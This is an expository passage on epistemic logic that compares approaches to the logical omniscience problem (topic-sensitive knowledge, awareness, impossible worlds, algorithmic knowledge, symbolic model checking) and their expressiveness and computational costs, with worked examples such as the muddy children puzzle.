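On their account, an agent knows A in a given frame of mind if and only if A is true in every possible world the frame leaves open and the topic of A is part of the frame's topic. "Not", "and" and "or" add nothing to a sentence's topic.

Hawke and colleagues disagree with Rasmussen about the principle in the first row. In his logic, an agent can know "p and q" without yet knowing p, because splitting a conjunction is an inference and takes time. They reply with the example of Jones, who is horrendously late. If people had to infer from this that Jones is late, someone could know that he was horrendously late but not that he was late, because they had not yet made the inference. That sounds absurd, but less so for a conjunction with thousands of parts, which their rule also covers.

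The topic condition blocks an inference only when the conclusion introduces a topic that the premises lack. Tess's rules mention every lamp, so if she has all of them in one frame of mind, the model still implies that she knows the red lamp is lit. In Nina's case, "8,633 is composite" is true in every possible world and has the same topic as the trivial sentence "8,633 is composite or it is not". The model therefore implies that if she knows the trivial sentence, she also knows that 8,633 is composite.

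Hawke and colleagues raise this problem themselves, using Goldbach's conjecture as the example, and accept that their system needs refinement. They consider adding mathematically impossible situations, where Goldbach's conjecture could be false even if it is in fact true. To handle an agent who knows the axioms of arithmetic and the trivial sentence together, they would also need logically impossible worlds, which they fear would make contents as fine-grained as sentences. They prefer to let an agent know the parts of a conjunction in separate frames of mind. But Jago describes a student who writes all the premises of a proof on one page and joins them into a single conjunction. She has them all in one frame of mind and still fails to believe most of what follows from them.

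### What could decide between the replies

A modeller who reads K as implicit knowledge does not need any of these replies, since Tess's information settles that the red lamp is lit. Jago's reply suits theorists who want to keep impossible worlds and the rule that an agent knows what is true in all the worlds she considers possible. The dynamic reply suits theories that describe knowledge as what an agent has derived or can compute. Artemov and Kuznets's test suits those of these theories that represent knowledge by sentences and can record proofs. The topic condition fits awareness models and truthmaker semantics. It can be combined with the dynamic reply, using topics to decide which consequences an agent knows without further reasoning and the resources that inference requires to decide how long the others take.

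Mathematics could settle only part of the dispute. A proof that NP and co-NP differ would show unconditionally that modal logics fail the weak test. If the two classes are equal, the single-agent version of S5 could pass it with a suitable proof system. The original goal was an agent who misses distant consequences but never a single step, and no theorem could make that possible because the induction already rules it out.

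Experiments are relevant to models of human beings. Solaki surveys findings on how people deduce, reflect on their own beliefs and reason about other people's, and concludes that they fall short of the standard model in all three. However, mistakes alone do not refute a claim about competence. Somebody who knows that it has started to rain, and that she will get wet if it rains, may be distracted by a passing car before she concludes that she will get wet. As Bjerring points out, she still has the capacity to draw that conclusion.

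A more informative experiment would give people problems like Tess's and vary one thing at a time. Models that assign an amount of effort to each inference would be supported if errors and response times grew steadily with the number of steps and differed between rules, even when all the premises were on one page. If most errors disappeared once people saw the premises together, fragmentation would be the better explanation. Hawke and colleagues support fragmentation with memory research suggesting that people store information in separate parts and search only some of them at a time. If errors were concentrated where the conclusion introduced an unfamiliar concept, the topic condition would explain them. Jago's student gives us reason to expect that effort would explain a good deal. But no pattern of errors would show whether somebody who has just learned "p and q" already knows p before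 she thinks about it, because that also depends on what we mean by "know".

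## What the approaches can express and what they cost

Four of the approaches can exactly reproduce any complete record of which sentences Nina knows and which she does not. Halpern and Pucella review this theorem in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* and credit it to Heinrich Wansing's 1990 work and the textbook by Fagin and colleagues.

### One possible world is enough

Let F be any finite list of sentences, even a contradictory one. Each approach has a model with a single possible world, where any consistent set of basic facts can hold and the agent knows exactly the sentences in F:

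| Approach | What the modeller adds to the world |
|---|---|
| Syntactic | F itself, as the list of what the agent knows |
| Awareness | F as the awareness set, and no accessible worlds |
| Algorithmic knowledge | An algorithm that returns "Yes" for the sentences in F and "?" for all others |
| Impossible worlds | One accessible world, an impossible one where exactly the sentences in F are true |

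The awareness model works because of a technicality. If no world is accessible, every sentence counts as true at all accessible worlds, because there is none where it is false. The awareness set alone then determines what the agent knows.

Because F can be any list, no law about knowledge holds in all of these models:

- If F is empty, the agent knows no logical truths, so necessitation fails.
- If F contains p and "if p then q" but not q, distribution fails.
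- If F contains only p, the agent knows p without knowing that she knows it.
- If p is also false, she "knows" something false.

Halpern and Pucella prove that the only laws left are those of propositional logic, which treat K(p) as a basic fact unconnected with p. The approaches are therefore equally expressive only because, without further restrictions, none of them implies anything about agents in general. Even then, an algorithm can match an infinite list only if a program can decide which sentences are on it, whereas the other three approaches can match any list.

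### When some possible world must be open

The equivalence also fails if at least one possible world must be accessible to the agent. This requirement does not affect syntactic or algorithmic models, where knowledge does not depend on the accessible worlds. In an awareness model, it means that everything the agent believes must be true together at some possible world. She can still believe "p and q" without believing p, if p is outside her awareness set, but she can't believe both "p and q" and not-p. The same restriction applies to impossible-worlds models if at least one accessible world has to be possible. If all the accessible worlds can be impossible, she can believe any contradiction.

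The awareness and impossible-worlds approaches also represent beliefs about beliefs differently. Suppose the same worlds are accessible from every possible world, as in Halpern and Pucella's models, and Rosa believes that she believes q.

1. In an impossible-worlds model, "Rosa believes q" is true at some accessible possible world.
2. By the rule for belief at possible worlds, q is then true at every accessible world, so Rosa really does believe q.
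3. In an awareness model, her awareness set can vary between worlds. It may contain q at the world she considers possible but not at the actual world.
4. She then believes that she believes q, but she is mistaken.

This difference disappears for knowledge in the S5 versions, where every possible world, including the actual one, is accessible. Both approaches then satisfy the same laws, and the only law about K is that what the agent knows is true.

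### Adding probability

The two approaches differ more sharply in how they handle probability. Halpern and Pucella use the example of an agent who assigns a probability of 1/3 to "n is prime". Suppose Nina does this for 8,633, which is composite.

In an awareness model whose worlds respect arithmetic, "8,633 is prime" is false everywhere, so its probability is 0. The modeller can leave sentences about this probability out of Nina's awareness set, so that she doesn't know it is 0, but this doesn't change the probability itself. Halpern and Pucella find this acceptable if the probability is objective, but not if it is meant to be Nina's own credence.

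With impossible worlds, the modeller can give a weight of 2/3 to a world where 8,633 is composite and 1/3 to an impossible world where it is prime. But other choices are just as legitimate:

| World | Weight | "8,633 is prime" | "8,633 is composite" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 0.5 | False | True |
| Impossible | 0.3 | True | False |
| Impossible | 0.2 | True | True |

The weights add up to 1, but Nina's credence in "prime" is 0.5 and her credence in "composite" is 0.7, for a total of 1.2. If neither sentence were true at the last world, the total would be 0.8. Halpern and Pucella prove that without further restrictions, the only limits are that every credence lies between 0 and 1 and that whatever the agent knows has a credence above 0.

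This freedom lets the model describe Nina's uncertainty, but it also allows prices that guarantee she loses money. At her prices of 50p and 70p, she would pay £1.20 for two tickets that together pay exactly £1. A logical inductor can also start with prices like these, but its traders gradually force it to correct them, whereas an impossible-worlds model has no mechanism for correcting them.

### Choosing by the source of the ignorance

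Halpern and Pucella advise modellers to choose an approach based on why the agent is not omniscient. If she lacks some of the vocabulary, they recommend awareness sets that contain every sentence in the vocabulary she has. They add that economists' standard models of unawareness amount to this.

If an agent lacks computing power and the modeller knows her method, algorithmic knowledge is the natural choice. If the method is unknown, the modeller can use an awareness model instead. Suppose Alice wonders whether an eavesdropper, Eve, has read a message, but doesn't know how Eve would decrypt it. Alice can include some worlds where Eve is aware of the contents and others where she isn't, and give each group a probability.

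They recommend impossible worlds for modeling an agent who is mistaken about what is possible. Suppose someone can't tell that 8,641 is prime. An awareness model can describe her with a single world, in which the number is prime but she is not aware that it is. This model correctly implies that she doesn't know the number is prime, but it leaves out that she considers it possible that the number is composite.

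The difficulty is deciding which impossible worlds to include. Halpern and Pucella suggest starting from a rough description of the situation and deleting whatever fails a simple test. For example, we could apply this to the three numbers that Nina and Omar examined: 8,633, 8,635 and 8,641.

1. Start with a world for every combination of "prime" and "composite", which gives 2³ = 8 worlds. Only one is possible.
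2. A test that looks at the last digit shows that 8,635 is divisible by 5. This deletes four worlds.
3. Trying divisors up to 89 shows that 8,633 is composite, which deletes two more.
4. Trying divisors up to 92 shows that 8,641 is prime, and only the possible world is left.

This removes much of the arbitrariness, but the test is itself an algorithm, so the modeller needs the same information about Nina as in algorithmic knowledge. The worlds are still useful because they record what she considers possible in the meantime and because the modeller can assign them probabilities.

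Rough descriptions can also produce impossible worlds by accident. In another of Halpern and Pucella's examples, one rule permits female students to play sports and another forbids female faculty from playing. Someone who lists the possible cases without comparing the rules will include a woman who is both a student and a faculty member, and who is therefore both permitted and forbidden to play.

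### Checking a model or deriving a consequence

A modeller also has to consider how much computation it takes to answer a question. A program can use the labelling method in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) to check whether a sentence, such as "Ben knows that Ava knows the colour of her first card", is true in a given Kripke model.

1. List the parts of the sentence from simple to complex: "the first card is red", its negation, "Ava knows it is red", "Ava knows it is not red", "one or the other", and finally "Ben knows that".
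2. Take the parts in order and label each of the four worlds with whether that part is true there.
3. For "Ava knows" and "Ben knows", look up the labels at the accessible worlds.

This takes 6 × 4 = 24 labels. In general, the number of steps is at most the number of parts multiplied by the total number of worlds and accessibility links in the model. Computer scientists call this procedure model checking.

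If the situation is described by sentences, the program has to decide whether the answer follows from them. This problem is co-NP-complete for one S5 agent, as in propositional logic, and PSPACE-complete for two or more. PSPACE contains every problem solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes, and nobody knows a fast method for its hardest problems. If the language has an operator for common knowledge, as in the short description of the muddy children, the problem is EXPTIME-complete. No program can then answer every such question in polynomial time, because P and EXPTIME are provably different.

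Sentences can therefore save memory, as with 30 muddy children or a deal in poker, but reasoning with them may take more time in the worst case. Carla, however, needed only three short steps to work out that she was muddy.

Storing worlds sometimes takes less space than storing sentences. A Horn rule has a form such as "if p and q, then r". If two worlds satisfy a set of Horn rules, so does the world where the only true facts are those true in both. A program can therefore store a few characteristic worlds and generate the rest by combining them. According to *Incremental Recompilation of Knowledge*, some sets of worlds are much shorter in this form than as Horn rules, and others are much shorter as Horn rules. A program can combine two bodies of information stored as rules by joining the lists, but if they are stored as characteristic worlds, no polynomial-time method for combining them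 exists unless P equals NP.

Halpern and Vardi argued in *Model Checking vs. Theorem Proving* (1991) that it may be more useful to represent an agent's knowledge by a model and check sentences in it than to store a collection of sentences and prove things from them. A good example is the analysis of the muddy children puzzle by eliminating possible worlds, which Fagin and colleagues credit to Halpern and Vardi. Theorem proving for knowledge had seen little practical use, partly because of its complexity, and *Logic Column 19* (2007) describes how researchers turned to model checking in the early 1990s.

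But a model checker tests whether a sentence is true in one model, while a prover tests whether it follows from the description. The results are sure to agree only if the model is exact. In the two-world model of Artemov's coin, a model checker would quickly confirm that Bob knows that Alice knows how the coin landed, although this does not follow from the description. Model checking is fast partly because the modeller already made some decisions while building the model.

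### Storing a huge model in a small space

The usual reply to the complaint that models are too large is that a program need not list the worlds. Symbolic model checkers store the set of worlds as a binary decision diagram, a flow chart of yes/no questions in which different paths can share their later parts. In the muddy children puzzle with 30 children, suppose the father has just said that at least one is muddy. The first question in the diagram is whether the first child is muddy. If so, the world belongs to the model. If not, the next question is whether the second child is muddy, and so on. Thirty questions are enough to represent more than a billion worlds. After 14 rounds in which nobody raises a hand, at least 15 children must be muddy, and the diagram still needs only 240 questions.

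The accessibility relations are also short. The program lists the facts each child can observe, which takes only 870 entries, and two worlds are related for a child if they agree on the facts she can observe. *Exploiting Asymmetry in Logic Puzzles* (2023) explains that decision diagrams suit such puzzles because they can leave out a fact that makes no difference, such as mud on a child's own forehead, which she can't see.

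By the early 1990s, engineers had used decision diagrams to check hardware designs with over 10¹⁰⁰ states, more than the number of worlds in Pollock's 300-question example.

Compact storage does not make every question easy. Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking*, prove that checking a sentence about knowledge in a model stored this way is PSPACE-complete. (DEL is dynamic epistemic logic, which describes how knowledge changes, but the result holds even without any changes.) Their proof translates questions of the form "for every value of this, is there a value of that?" into questions about knowledge. Carla and Dan can illustrate the idea, before their father has spoken:

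1. Carla can see everything except her own forehead. She therefore knows a statement exactly when it is true whether or not she is muddy.
2. Dan can see everything except his own forehead. He considers a statement possible exactly when it is true for at least one state of his forehead.
3. So "Carla knows that Dan considers it possible that their foreheads match" means "for every state of Carla's forehead, there is a state of Dan's that matches it".

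With more facts and agents, such questions can alternate many times between "for every" and "there is", and deciding them is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. Checking a compactly stored model is therefore no longer guaranteed to be fast, and it is in the same complexity class as deriving consequences from sentences.

A program can save memory by going through the worlds one at a time without storing them, but this may take exponential time. SMCDEL, a working model checker, uses decision diagrams instead, and these can become too large. Their size can depend heavily on the order in which they test the variables. Suppose somebody announces "(a₁ and b₁) or (a₂ and b₂) or …" with twenty pairs, the sentence that grew to over a million clauses in Levesque's normal form. A diagram that tests all the a's before the b's needs 2,097,152 nodes, while one that tests each pair together needs only 40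 tests.

Behnke and colleagues report that symbolic models outperform explicit ones in benchmarks. They recommend writing a system's description directly in symbolic form, because building the full Kripke model first would already use up the memory. They also study mental programs, which describe accessibility by instructions such as "make p true or false". Model checking with mental programs is also PSPACE-complete. Translating a mental program into a decision diagram can make it exponentially longer, and they conjecture the same for the reverse translation. They had not yet compared the speed of the two methods.

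### The approaches side by side

In this table, "keeps" means that an approach still makes the demand on the agent, and "drops" means that it does not.

| Approach | Logical omniscience | Realizability | Knowledge of the model | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kripke model, worlds listed | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Often 2ⁿ worlds for n facts | Polynomial in the model's size |
| Kripke model, decision diagrams | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Often small, exponential at worst | PSPACE-complete |
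| Set of sentences | Keeps | Keeps | Drops | Often small | PSPACE-complete for two or more S5 agents |
| Fragments or questions | Keeps within each one | Keeps | Not addressed | One set of worlds or answers for each | Not specified |
| Derivation or algorithm | Drops | Needed for soundness | Drops | Whatever the method uses | Whatever the method takes |
| Impossible worlds | Drops | Keeps | Drops | Up to 2ᵏ worlds for k unsettled questions | Polynomial in the model's size |
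| Levesque's situations | Keeps for a weaker logic | Keeps | Drops | Small only if the normal form is short | Fast in normal form |
| Awareness | Keeps within the agent's vocabulary | Keeps within that vocabulary | Drops | A Kripke model plus awareness sets | Polynomial in the model's size |
| Reflective oracles | Keeps | Keeps, with a larger model class | All agents share an oracle | Unlimited | Unlimited |
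| Credal sets | Keeps | Weakens | Keeps | Depends on the hypotheses | Polynomial for some problems, NP-hard for similar ones |
| Logical induction | Drops, except in the limit | Drops, within a fixed language | Drops | Very large | Very slow |

Four of the approaches can reproduce any record of past answers, so such a record gives no reason to prefer one of them over another. A better test would be to fit each model to part of the record and then compare the models' predictions about new questions. For example, given 8,639, whose smallest prime factor is 53, Nina's algorithm returns "?", while an awareness set based on her vocabulary predicts that she knows the number is composite.

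One could compare a prover with a symbolic model checker by giving them the same written stories and measuring the memory and time each uses, the work of translating each story, and the number of conclusions that don't follow from it. The model checker should draw correct conclusions about the muddy children, whose story has an exact model, but some wrong ones about the coin. Learners such as infra-Bayesian agents need a different test, which measures how much reward they lose in an environment where events sometimes occur that none of their precise hypotheses allows.
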